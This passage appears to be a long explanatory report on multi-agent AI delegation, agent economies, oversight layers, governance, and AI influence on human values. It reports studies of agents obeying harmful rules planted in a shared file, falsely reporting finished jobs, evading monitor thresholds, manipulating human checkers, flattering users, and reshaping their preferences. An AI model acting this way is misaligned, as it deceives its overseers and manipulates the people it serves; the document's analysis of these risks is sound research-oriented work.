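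### Why loyal agents are not enough

The nurse tells her assistant that Grace, the carer her father knows, should visit him once he is properly awake, and that talking matters more than washing. The assistant asks the agency's agent for a morning visit from a familiar carer, with time for conversation. The agency's agent asks a scheduling agent for 45 minutes from anyone who has visited him before. The scheduling agent asks a routing agent for a stop at his address before noon. The routing agent finds that a seven o'clock stop saves eleven minutes of driving, and every agent has done what the one before it asked.

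*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains failures in delegation between AI agents with an idea from management theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. For present AI models, this covers almost anything that doesn't break a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents in a chain. An agent may also be reluctant to challenge whoever instructs it, and a more capable agent may leave out something it wrongly assumes the next one knows.

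If each hand-off keeps a share r of the original intent, then after n hand-offs the share that survives is rⁿ. With r at 98% and 20 hand-offs,

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so a third of the intent has gone. Now suppose someone compares the work with the nurse's original request after every fifth hand-off and restores whatever is missing. The loss never builds up over more than five steps, and the share never falls below

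0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

Checking against the original request matters because, if each agent compares its work only with the instruction it received, twenty checks could all pass with a 98% match while the chain loses a third of what the nurse meant.

The 98% figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that intent is a single quantity, that every hand-off loses the same share of what is left, and that no agent recovers what an earlier one dropped. Agents with good common sense might recover some of it, for example by guessing that an old man would rather sleep past seven. The calculation also assumes perfect checks. If each check restored only half of the missing intent, about 83% would remain at the twentieth hand-off, just before the last check. Some details, such as Grace's name, are either passed on or lost completely.

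Shorter chains would not settle conflicts between principals. Eleven nurses may want the same early finish, and more loyal assistants would only bargain harder for it. Some assistants may also bargain better than others, so the nurse with the cheapest one might get the night shifts. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

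Agents can also produce results that no principal chose. Tomašev and colleagues note in *Distributional AGI Safety* that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without exchanging messages. If the town's landlords each told an agent to get a fair return, rents could rise as though the landlords had agreed to raise them, which would come close to an emergent goal.

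Agents have shown some of these weaknesses in tests. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, summarises the study *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing six agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of computers. The researchers planted harmful rules in a shared file that the agents treated as a constitution, and about half of the agents downstream obeyed them. One exchange set off a nine-day conversation between agents because they were never told to stop. But the agents also refused many attacks and sometimes warned each other, unprompted, about suspicious requests. Because the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, the study shows what can go wrong but not how often it would.

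### Following a task down the chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a procedure for handing over work. The delegating agent starts with a task and an assessment of how serious, uncertain and reversible it is. It splits the task into parts, invites agents or people to bid for them, and gives each winner a contract that sets its role and limits, how often it reports, and what happens if it fails. It then monitors the work and can replace a contractor partway through.

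The central rule, "contract-first decomposition", is that an agent hands over part of a task only if someone can check the result. If a part is too subjective or expensive to check, the agent splits it again until the available tests can check each piece. This suits boiler repairs, but applied to the father's visits it would produce a meal, a wash and a dose of medicine, each easy to verify, with the conversation left over. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by saying that highly subjective tasks usually need a person to specify what is wanted and respond to several attempts, and that the agent should reserve some parts of a task for people. The procedure therefore depends on the agent noticing which parts to reserve.

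It can also fail when agents skip contracts and checks to save money, as they may when a task is short, predictable and unimportant. The seven o'clock visit was such a task. Skipping them is reasonable for any one visit, but the town's plan consists largely of thousands of such visits.

Another proposal is to build "cognitive friction" into agents, so that they question requests that break no rule but are ambiguous in context. The routing agent might then have asked whether seven was too early. But if each of 20 agents in a chain independently questioned 5% of its tasks, about 64% of chains would produce at least one question, and somebody would have to answer them.

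Engineers are also designing ways to record who authorised an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that ties an agent to a responsible human owner and gives it limited powers for a limited time, such as permission to trade up to $50,000 between two dates. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a limit on how many times agents may pass authority on, and a rule that several principals must approve the authority before it takes effect. The hospital could require three of a ward's five senior nurses to agree before an agent changed the night shifts. Such limits are easier to enforce on the resources an agent can reach than on everything it might do with them. They would stop an agent that exceeded its powers, but they would not have stopped the routing agent from sending Grace at seven, because it was authorised to do so.

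### Walls, auctions and missions

*Virtual Agent Economies* moves from single chains to the whole market in which agents deal with each other. It classifies agent economies by origin, meaning whether people designed them deliberately or they grew up without a plan, and by permeability, meaning how much they and the ordinary economy affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading for an unplanned and highly permeable economy, in which agents trade alongside people. They compare its danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

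Designers could partly separate an agent economy from the human one. The town's agents might trade in credits that they could exchange for pounds only at supervised points and up to a daily limit, so that a crash in credits would not empty anybody's bank account. No single firm or council could maintain this separation alone, because any participant that exchanged credits freely would reconnect the two economies. The separation also cannot be complete, because an agent economy with no connection to the human one would be useless. When agents trade hospital shifts, for example, they change which evenings nurses work.

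Within the wall, agents could share out scarce resources by auction, an idea that comes from Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same budget, and the agents need permission to bid and a good understanding of what their users want. Suppose the town has ten hours a week in a shared greenhouse and ten trips in a minibus. The widower values a greenhouse hour at 3 points and a trip at 1, while the nurse values a trip at 3 and an hour at 1. If they split everything equally, each gets five hours and five trips, worth 20 points. If each agent instead has 100 credits, the widower's can buy all the greenhouse hours at 10 credits each and the nurse's can buy all the trips at the same price. Each user then gets 30 points.

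The result passes Dworkin's envy test because neither the nurse nor the widower would swap with the other. The widower would value the nurse's trips at only 10 points.

But agents apply this test using the preferences they have on record. If the widower wants to raise seedlings himself, but his agent has recorded only that he wants seedlings, it may sell his greenhouse hours, buy trays of plants and calculate that he envies nobody. Tomašev and colleagues accept that better agents may still bid more skilfully with the same budget, and that the town would need another arrangement for people who have no agent or don't want one. Equal budgets are also unfair to someone who needs the minibus because she can't walk, a problem Dworkin tried to solve with an insurance scheme. The auction doesn't help with shared goods either. Residents who want the old market to stay open want this for the whole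 town, and it can't be part of any one person's bundle of credits and trips.

Early experiments with pairs of bidding agents have had good results, provided the agents could foresee what they would lose later by conceding. Equal-budget auctions across a whole town would be on a much larger scale than these experiments.

A "mission" market aims at a shared goal, which people must have chosen by an acceptable process. It also needs a currency that rewards progress towards the goal and a way to check what each agent contributed. Suppose the council's mission is to reduce loneliness among people over seventy, and agents earn credits for each verified social contact. When the housing agent gets the widower to a lunch, the agents that found the lunch and the lift receive part of the credit. The market can respond quickly, without a planner assigning tasks.

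This approach can also go wrong quickly. Agents that earn credits for a widower's lunches may arrange far too many of them. Governments have already tried mission-led policies without AI, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that in many areas these have yet to succeed. They report five criticisms: planners oversimplify the goal, govern from the top, consult too narrow a range of people, favour particular firms or solutions, and cause damage elsewhere. Faster agents would not solve any of these problems, and could make the damage elsewhere worse.

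Small local currencies have a better record. Time banks, in which people earn credit by helping each other, have sometimes increased participation and links within communities, although many have struggled to attract users. They show that a special currency can help people coordinate, but not whether it would steer software agents. Tomašev and colleagues call for supervised pilots on well-defined jobs, such as managing energy on a university campus or water in one farming district.

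### Taxes, brakes and overseers

*Distributional AGI Safety* treats the market's rules as the first of four layers of defence. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside law. The framework responds to the concern that a network of agents could become generally intelligent, but most of it would also apply to agents that only run a town.

Under the market rules, an agent that fills a shared database with material that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because the excess makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. An agent would post a bond before taking on risky work and lose it if an independent overseer found it negligent. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose suspiciously fast. Stock exchanges already halt trading in much this way, so this is one of the less speculative parts of the plan.

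Defence in depth works if the layers fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses one harmful plan in ten, and the misses are independent, only one harmful plan in 10,000 gets past them all. But if one harmful plan in 100 exploits a weakness that all four layers share, perhaps because the layers rely on the same AI model, at least that many get through, and adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would not stop them.

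*Virtual Agent Economies* describes a system in which AI overseers watch every transaction, automated judges examine what the overseers flag, and human experts see only the hardest, newest or most serious cases. If the town's agents made a million decisions a week, the overseers flagged 1%, and the judges referred 1% of those to people, people would see 100 of them. They could manage that many, but machines would have chosen all 100. An old man's early visit would not reach them, because it is not hard, new or serious.

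Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses. Any channel that lets agents do something useful can also let harm out. A capable system might flood its human checkers with requests or manipulate them. Safety checks take time and computing, so careless agents may undercut careful ones unless customers will pay more for a certificate. Agents may also learn to stay just below any limit that triggers an investigation, so monitors should keep some limits secret and change them. Secrecy makes sense against fraud, but it means that residents couldn't know all the rules restraining the town's agents.

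Taxes and brakes can stop agents from crashing the market or robbing people, but a town needs something else to direct the agents towards what its residents want. According to the framework's conclusion, many of these measures are not yet fully developed.

### Roles and separated powers

Courts and parliaments deal with a similar problem among people. Evans and colleagues argue that the usual way of aligning AI models, in which people correct a model's answers during training, resembles a parent correcting a child and can't extend to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which agents could have roles similar to those in a courtroom. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them.

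AI systems in different institutions would also check each other. A labour department's AI might examine whether a company's hiring algorithm disadvantages some groups, and a court's AI might test whether a government risk assessment meets constitutional standards. In the town, the tenants' association could have an agent that audits the housing agent. People would hold some of these roles, and no human institution or AI system would regulate itself.

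Having agents check one another has advantages over trusting each agent to be good. An auditor with different instructions and a different employer has a reason to look for what the housing agent missed. The comparison with a courtroom is weaker, however, if one AI model fills every role, because the judge may find the attorney's mistakes convincing when it would have made them too. Human judges and attorneys are different people who trained separately, care about their reputations and can go to prison for taking bribes. Evans and colleagues wrote a short perspective and did not test any such institution.

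Anbang Ruan, who works at a blockchain organisation called the NetX Foundation, has a more detailed plan. He gives the name "logic monopoly" to the power of one agent to plan a task, carry it out and judge its own work. Existing software often assigns these jobs to separate agents, but usually only by instructing them to keep to their roles, which a faulty or hijacked agent can ignore. Ruan would divide each task between three branches:

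1. *Legislation* turns the principal's request into a contract that sets the goal and the limits.
2. *Execution* does the work inside a secure computing environment, with access only to what the contract allows.
3. *Adjudication* checks the result independently before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, and sends disputes to a higher body.

This would have caught some of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*, where agents reported that they had finished jobs when the system's state showed otherwise. It would not have helped the nurse's father, because separating powers protects a brief from the agents that carry it out, but someone still has to get the brief right. If the legislating agent writes "a stop before noon", the executing agent can comply and the adjudicating agent can confirm it, with all three working perfectly.

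Ruan concedes that the plan needs more theory to show why everyone affected should accept the higher body's rulings. The main illustration, a payment between companies in several countries, is a design rather than a trial. The paper has not been peer reviewed. The foundation's system has its own digital token, which gives the foundation a financial interest in the plan's adoption.

### Bargaining over reasons

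None of these institutions gives agents a better idea of what people care about. Edelman and colleagues, who proposed thick models of value, want to use them in negotiation and markets.

In the care home where residents want to stay up late and carers want to be home by nine, agents that know only those demands may settle on ten o'clock and disappoint everyone. If the agents also know that the residents mainly want company after supper, and that the carers with young children want to put them to bed, they could propose that the other carers take the evening shift, or that volunteers run a card game while one carer stays on call. The agents therefore need a record of each side's reasons. They use it to search for a plan that respects both, and the people concerned accept the plan or send it back.

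Sharing a person's reasons can give the other side an advantage. If the hospital's agent learns that the nurse would do almost anything to have Sundays with her father, it can demand more from her in return. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests cryptographic proofs that reveal one fact and hide the rest, so that an agent could prove it had enough money for a purchase without disclosing its whole budget. That works for a sum of money, but it is harder to find a plan that suits the nurse's reasons without revealing roughly what they are. Some conflicts would also remain even if both sides understood each other completely, as when two families want the only ground-floor flat.

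Market intermediaries would apply the same idea to buying. A care agency that sells visits by the hour has little reason to care what happens in them. An intermediary could buy visits for several hundred families, keep a thick record of what each family hopes the visits will do, and pay the agency more when the visits achieve this. Buying together would also give the families more bargaining power. But the intermediary is one more agent with its own interests, and if it judged the visits by a satisfaction score, it would recreate the problem the thick record was meant to avoid.

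Laukkonen and colleagues describe a related market in "middleware", software that sits between a general AI model and its user and adjusts how the model behaves. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, or an online community could set the tone and limits of the agents in its own space. Auditors would check whether a package upheld the values it advertised. Middleware would let people change an assistant's values without building a new model but, like steerable models, it would not settle shared decisions such as the town's rota.

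### Local rules and common standards

Someone has to write the rules for these markets, courts and intermediaries. Laukkonen and colleagues favour polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies make rules and there is no central authority. In a town, rules might come from the council, the hospital's staff, a tenants' association, a church and a professional body for carers, each with some power over the agents in its area.

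Their main argument is that a central body that tries to define a good life will end up imposing one group's answer, because what makes a life good depends on details that people know about their own circumstances and on trade-offs they see differently. They point to China, where the law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values set by the Communist Party. In other countries, a small number of scientists at a few companies currently make many of these choices. Local bodies can notice that a carer's visit comes too early for a particular man, and can try different rules, so a mistake in one place need not be repeated everywhere.

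People who dislike a local rule could also "fork and exit", which means copying the system, changing it and leaving. The risk of losing members gives each body a reason to listen. However, exit works best when a choice mostly affects the person who makes it. A mother can replace an AI tutor in an afternoon, but a nurse can't leave the rota without leaving her job, and a family that objects to a closed street would have to move house.

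The case for central standards is that weak rules in one place can undermine stricter rules elsewhere. Suppose safety checks add 10% to the cost of running a care agent. If one town requires them and the next does not, agencies will register their agents in the second town and undercut those that run the checks. The first town may then relax its rules too, although both towns would have preferred strict rules. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore argues for harmonised international standards, so that unsafe agents cannot operate from places with weaker rules. A crash or an attack can also spread from a badly governed market to a well-governed one, whose residents had no say in the rules that failed.

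Ruan adds that private agreements between organisations can't hold a system of many agents to human ends. Covering every pair among n organisations takes n(n − 1)/2 agreements, so ten organisations need 45 and a thousand need 499,500. No pair could see or stop a cartel that formed across the whole network. This is a good argument against relying only on bilateral contracts, but a weaker one against polycentric governance, because local bodies can adopt standard contracts and join wider federations.

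Central bodies are also prone to capture. A single registry that can identify every agent and switch it off is useful to whoever controls it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or even the agents themselves, might take over such a body and use its powers against everyone else.

The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some central control may be tolerable for safety, but not for decisions about the good life. That suggests common rules on identity, emergency shutdown and accident reporting, with local control over what agents are for. Both camps also discuss "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private firms to check that agents achieve them. These firms would bring technical skill that governments often lack, but they might compete by being lenient.

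The boundary between safety and ends will cause disputes. A central regulator could call unsupervised play a safety hazard and so decide for every town how children should grow up. Local bodies can also repeat the failure that made governance necessary. The hospital board approves the rota, the housing committee approves the flats and the school governors approve the new hours, but nobody approves their combined effect on the nurse's family. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend arbitration when bodies conflict, and standing teams that monitor how agents behave, like the teams that respond to cyberattacks. But someone has to bring a dispute to arbitration, and the nurse might not know whom to complain about.

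Some of the groundwork exists. The Linux Foundation oversees the protocols that many agents use to reach tools and each other, and a public exercise in the United States produced a constitution that shaped a real model. But Laukkonen and colleagues say that few institutional arrangements for aligning AI have been tried at scale. The evidence for polycentric governance comes mostly from human institutions, such as communities that manage their own fisheries or irrigation, where people act at human speed and usually know each other.

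### When a person is more than a rubber stamp

Almost all these plans keep a human in charge somewhere. At the hospital, that person might be a manager who approves changes to the rota. If the agents send her 600 changes in an eight-hour shift, she has 48 seconds for each. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise well, and say we need to find an equivalent for a person who oversees agents. But time is only part of the problem, since a manager with an hour for each change might still approve whatever she saw.

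In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a better test of whether people have meaningful control over autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. The test has two conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. For example, if a change in a nurse's childcare is a good reason to change her shift, the rota should change too. The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or operates the system, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

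On this account, having a person approve every decision is neither necessary nor sufficient. A heating system can meet both conditions without anyone approving each temperature change, if it responds to the residents' needs and an engineer understands it and answers for it. The manager with her 600 changes may meet neither, because her approval doesn't make the rota respond to the nurses' reasons and she can't foresee what most of the changes will do. If a credential named her as the agent's owner, everyone would know whom to blame, but she would still lack the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

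The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. A rota might respond perfectly to the hospital's wish to save money without reflecting the nurses' reasons at all. It would then be under human control, but not under the control of the people whose lives it arranges. Meeting the conditions for the whole town would therefore require first deciding whose reasons the rota should respond to, which is the sort of decision Estlund's and Pettit's arguments are about.

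Tracing is hardest when many agents produce a result together. Each landlord might understand his own pricing agent without anyone understanding that the agents would jointly raise rents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could treat a group of agents as one entity, as it treats a company. Tenants could then sue the group, but there still might be no one who saw the increase coming, and a fine paid from pooled deposits gives no particular person a reason to look for such increases in advance.

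A town could appoint an official to answer for what its agents do together. She would need the power to pause them, enough time to investigate, and software that can reconstruct from the records how the seven o'clock visit came about. That software would probably use AI too, so she would have to know when to doubt it. The council could test whether she did by hiding a few plans it knew were bad among those she reviewed and counting how many she stopped.

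## Does relying on AI change the judgement it is meant to serve?

Hiding bad plans among good ones tests the official only if she can still recognise a bad plan. After three years of reading plans that agents wrote, she might judge plans by the agents' standards. Residents' judgement could change in the same way. Suppose the housing agent tells the widower every week how peaceful his evenings are, and by spring he says that peace is what he wants most. Even if the agent then serves that wish perfectly, this is little evidence that it serves him well, because the agent helped to produce the wish.

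Parents, teachers, churches and advertisers all influence people's values, so influence alone is not an objection to AI. There is more reason to worry if an AI system benefits from changing people, and some common training methods could reward it for doing so.

### How a system can gain by changing the person

Most AI training assumes that a person has one fixed set of preferences, represented by a reward function that scores what the system does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change over time, partly in response to the system's own actions. Let a_t be what the system does at step t, and θ_t the person's state of mind at that step. If designers train the system to keep her satisfied at every moment, it maximises

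R(a_0; θ_0) + R(a_1; θ_1) + R(a_2; θ_2) + …,

where each action gets the score that she would give it at the time. This sounds considerate, but the system can raise the total by changing θ, her state of mind, as well as by choosing actions she already likes.

In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes such theories, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then over n steps the system earns

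−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2),

which is positive from the third step onwards. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he would have refused at the start.

Designers could make the system more short-sighted, which would protect Bob but can make other kinds of influence worse. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but loses readers' trust later, so a short-sighted system has no reason to avoid it. Designers could instead score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to change his mind.

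Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics can't show whether the influence is bad. If we keep the same numbers but replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which Bob hates at first and then loves, many people would approve of what the system does. Their deliberately simple examples prove that a system can have an incentive to change people, but only studies of people can show how easily it could do so.

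### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had voted on which policies to argue for and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did.

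AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over the debaters, though they had also had extra coaching by then. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

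In the last experiment, participants talked to AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Neither result shows that anyone's values changed. The policy experiments measured what people said, and people who had just read dozens of claims about a policy may have changed their minds only about whether it would work. The donations were real behaviour, but the donors may already have cared about children and learned what their money could do. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.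 One conversation may therefore do little lasting harm, but the town's agents would talk to residents every day for years, and we can't tell from these experiments what that would do.

### Flattery and dependence

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

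The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version *Science* published in 2026, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

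This finding comes closer to showing a changed value judgement than the persuasion experiments do, because participants judged their own conduct. But someone who decides she has nothing to apologise for may still believe that people in the wrong should apologise. The researchers also asked about intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

Sycophancy could do more damage when both sides of a quarrel consult AI. *When the market asks no price* reports that, on one benchmark, models supported both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. If the nurse and her neighbour each asked an AI about their parking dispute, each might come away certain that the other owed an apology.

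In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants talked every other day for three weeks to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI system, while a control group used none. The finding in the paper's title is about how people experience their relationships. That experience could gradually affect how they choose to live, but people can find their friends more tiring and still value friendship as much as before.

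### Asking AI for a verdict

People sometimes ask AI to make value judgements for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from a week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

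They illustrate the difference with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her into thinking that economic needs should come first, when that isn't what she believes. Or she might keep her own view but send the council an AI-written comment that doesn't express it.

Severe cases were rare. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, and severe outsourcing of moral judgement was rarer still. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the three problems at a moderate or severe level. People typically asked something like "am I wrong?", got a firm verdict on a partner or relative, and accepted it. An AI model classified the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95%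 of the time, although that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for harm, and they detected no case of someone actually adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own. Their method could detect such a case only if the person recognised the problem in the same conversation, so it would miss anyone whose values had shifted without their noticing. The study therefore shows what people ask AI to decide, but not whether their values change as a result.

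Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A developer that trained a model on these ratings might unintentionally encourage the problem. But when the researchers tested one of the models that score answers during training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged answers of this kind.

### When opinions come back as advice

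When an AI tells people what others think, it can also influence the opinions it later reports. Suppose the council's assistant tells residents that most of their neighbours want to sell the old market. Some defer to the apparent majority view, and the next survey finds even more support for selling. When the assistant reports this result, each resident takes it as fresh evidence, although it partly reflects her own earlier opinion.

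In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief. In their model, P people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people keep gathering evidence of their own. The adviser gives weight λ₁ to each person's opinion, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the adviser's. The group settles on a false answer if

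P × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which old opinions gain weight each time they pass to the adviser and back. If it exceeds one, they build up faster than new evidence can correct them. With 100 people, this happens once both weights are slightly above 0.1. But people may trust a summary less when it covers a larger group, so a bigger population doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. The model also assumes that the question has a true answer, and there may not be one about whether the town should keep its market.

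Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

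Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. It also shows what people typed rather than what they valued, since a woman who stops asking a chatbot about religion may have found a priest she likes. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2025 experimental study by Glickman and Sharot that supports one part of the loop. The study found that repeated exchanges with AI can amplify biases in people's perceptual, emotional and social judgements.

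### Skills that fade and wants that shrink

Reliance on AI could weaken people's judgement even if the AI never tried to persuade anyone. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this moral deskilling in 2015. She took the idea from studies of factories, where automatic tools gave machinists fewer chances to use their craft. Moral skills need practice too. When the nurses arranged their own swaps, they had to notice who was exhausted, ask for favours and refuse without causing offence. If an agent arranges every swap for ten years, they may get worse at all of this and at judging whether the agent is treating people well.

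Sharma and colleagues think losing a skill is disempowering only if people needed it to see their situation accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. They point out that people who use satellite navigation instead of the stars have lost a skill but no control over their lives. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, also warn of "cognitive deskilling" as people rely on AI for knowledge and advice.

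There is little direct evidence of moral deskilling so far. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that students who saw their AI tutor as sycophantic regulated their own studying less, depended on the tutor more and had less autonomy. But these were associations, and students who were already dependent may have preferred agreeable tutors. A better test would have one group of nurses arrange shift swaps with an agent for a year while another group did so without one, and then compare how the two groups handled new conflicts unaided.

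People's wants may also shrink to fit what they can get. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox neither chooses nor notices this change, and Elster contrasts him with people who, like the Stoics, deliberately train themselves to want less. The widower's wish for no friends might be of either kind, and his agent's records wouldn't show which.

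Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against measuring well-being by satisfaction. He cited a survey taken in India in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. The widows were not healthier. Sen thought they had learned to expect so little that they didn't see their condition as something to complain about.

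Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and were not angry about it. A government programme then taught them to see their situation as unjust, and they became much less satisfied. Most of us would say their judgement had improved, but an agent that maximised satisfaction would not have run the programme. Residents who have no real say over the agents' plans may likewise stop wanting one, which would raise the town's satisfaction scores.

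### Growth or manipulation?

Bob and the women in Andhra Pradesh both came to see the world differently because somebody set out to change them. It is hard to find a test by which the women's change is acceptable but not Bob's.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve of an AI's influence can fail to detect manipulation. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. But its designers trained it to maximise her eventual satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and sincerely approves of what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified at the start. Asking afterwards is least reliable when the manipulation is most thorough, because the person no longer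 objects to it. Sharma and colleagues found about fifty people who had apparently adopted conspiracy theories and similar beliefs that the AI had confirmed, and most of them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

We could ask for approval beforehand instead. That would protect Alice, but not Derek, whose story Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant encourages him, as he wants, and he becomes a poet and hates it. If the assistant follows only his original wishes, it will keep encouraging him to write poetry for the rest of his life. Requiring approval beforehand would also rule out some good changes. The women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, saw nothing wrong with their situation and might have declined the programme.

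Derek could leave better instructions, such as "help me become a poet unless I come to hate it". This is sensible, but it lets his later self overrule his earlier one, and an agent can influence the later self.

A more promising test is whether the person would accept how her judgement was changed if she could see the whole process. Alice would probably have objected if she had seen that her assistant was calming her fears because this raised its score. The test would also catch influence that people don't notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices who worked on programming problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots mostly didn't notice how sycophancy affected the answers they got.

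But some people would accept the process even if they saw all of it, because they have already given up their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues found users who called the AI "Master", asked its permission for routine decisions and told it that it knew best. Nothing about this arrangement was hidden from them, and a full record would probably not change their minds. They might object if they were thinking independently, but then their acceptance tells us something only if they are, and we need some other way to recognise that.

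People can also reject a good process even when they can see it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the less sycophantic chatbot directly corrected a novice who had misunderstood the problem. The novice ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals that designers might give a system when people's preferences can change. Each goal either allowed influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that it often prevented the system from acting. The strictest lets a system act only if none of the person's possible selves would prefer that it did nothing. That protects Bob from conversion, but it would also rule out the piano lessons if his present self hated them enough. The goal also requires a clear idea of what would happen if the system did nothing, and nobody could say how the widower's wishes would have developed in a town without agents.

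The three tests are still useful as warnings. Alice's change passes the first but fails the other two, and Derek's fails the first. A change that fails any of them deserves a closer look, especially if whoever caused it also gained from it. Removing the influence for a while also helps. The widower could spend a month with his sister, without the agent, and see whether he still wanted the quiet life. If he didn't, the agent had probably been sustaining the wish. If he did, that would be some evidence that the wish was his own, though habits and addictions can also outlast whatever caused them.

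### AI that asks more than it answers

The same power to persuade can improve people's judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy beliefs as well as into them, so the technique that changed Bob's mind might also change it back. They add that AI persuasion could leave people better informed if its claims were accurate. In their own experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

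How a system behaves matters more than whether people use one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chatting with an ordinary AI seems to have slightly weakened people's initial leanings, while chatting with a more sycophantic version did not. The students who thought their AI tutor challenged them also reported more autonomy. The groups that used the Habermas Machine often moved closer to agreement after criticising its drafts.

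In one study that *Tailored to you* (2026) cites, people reported following AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But people don't accept everything that AI tells them. Landes and colleagues found that they may be less willing to take its moral advice when the reasons given for it are absurd.

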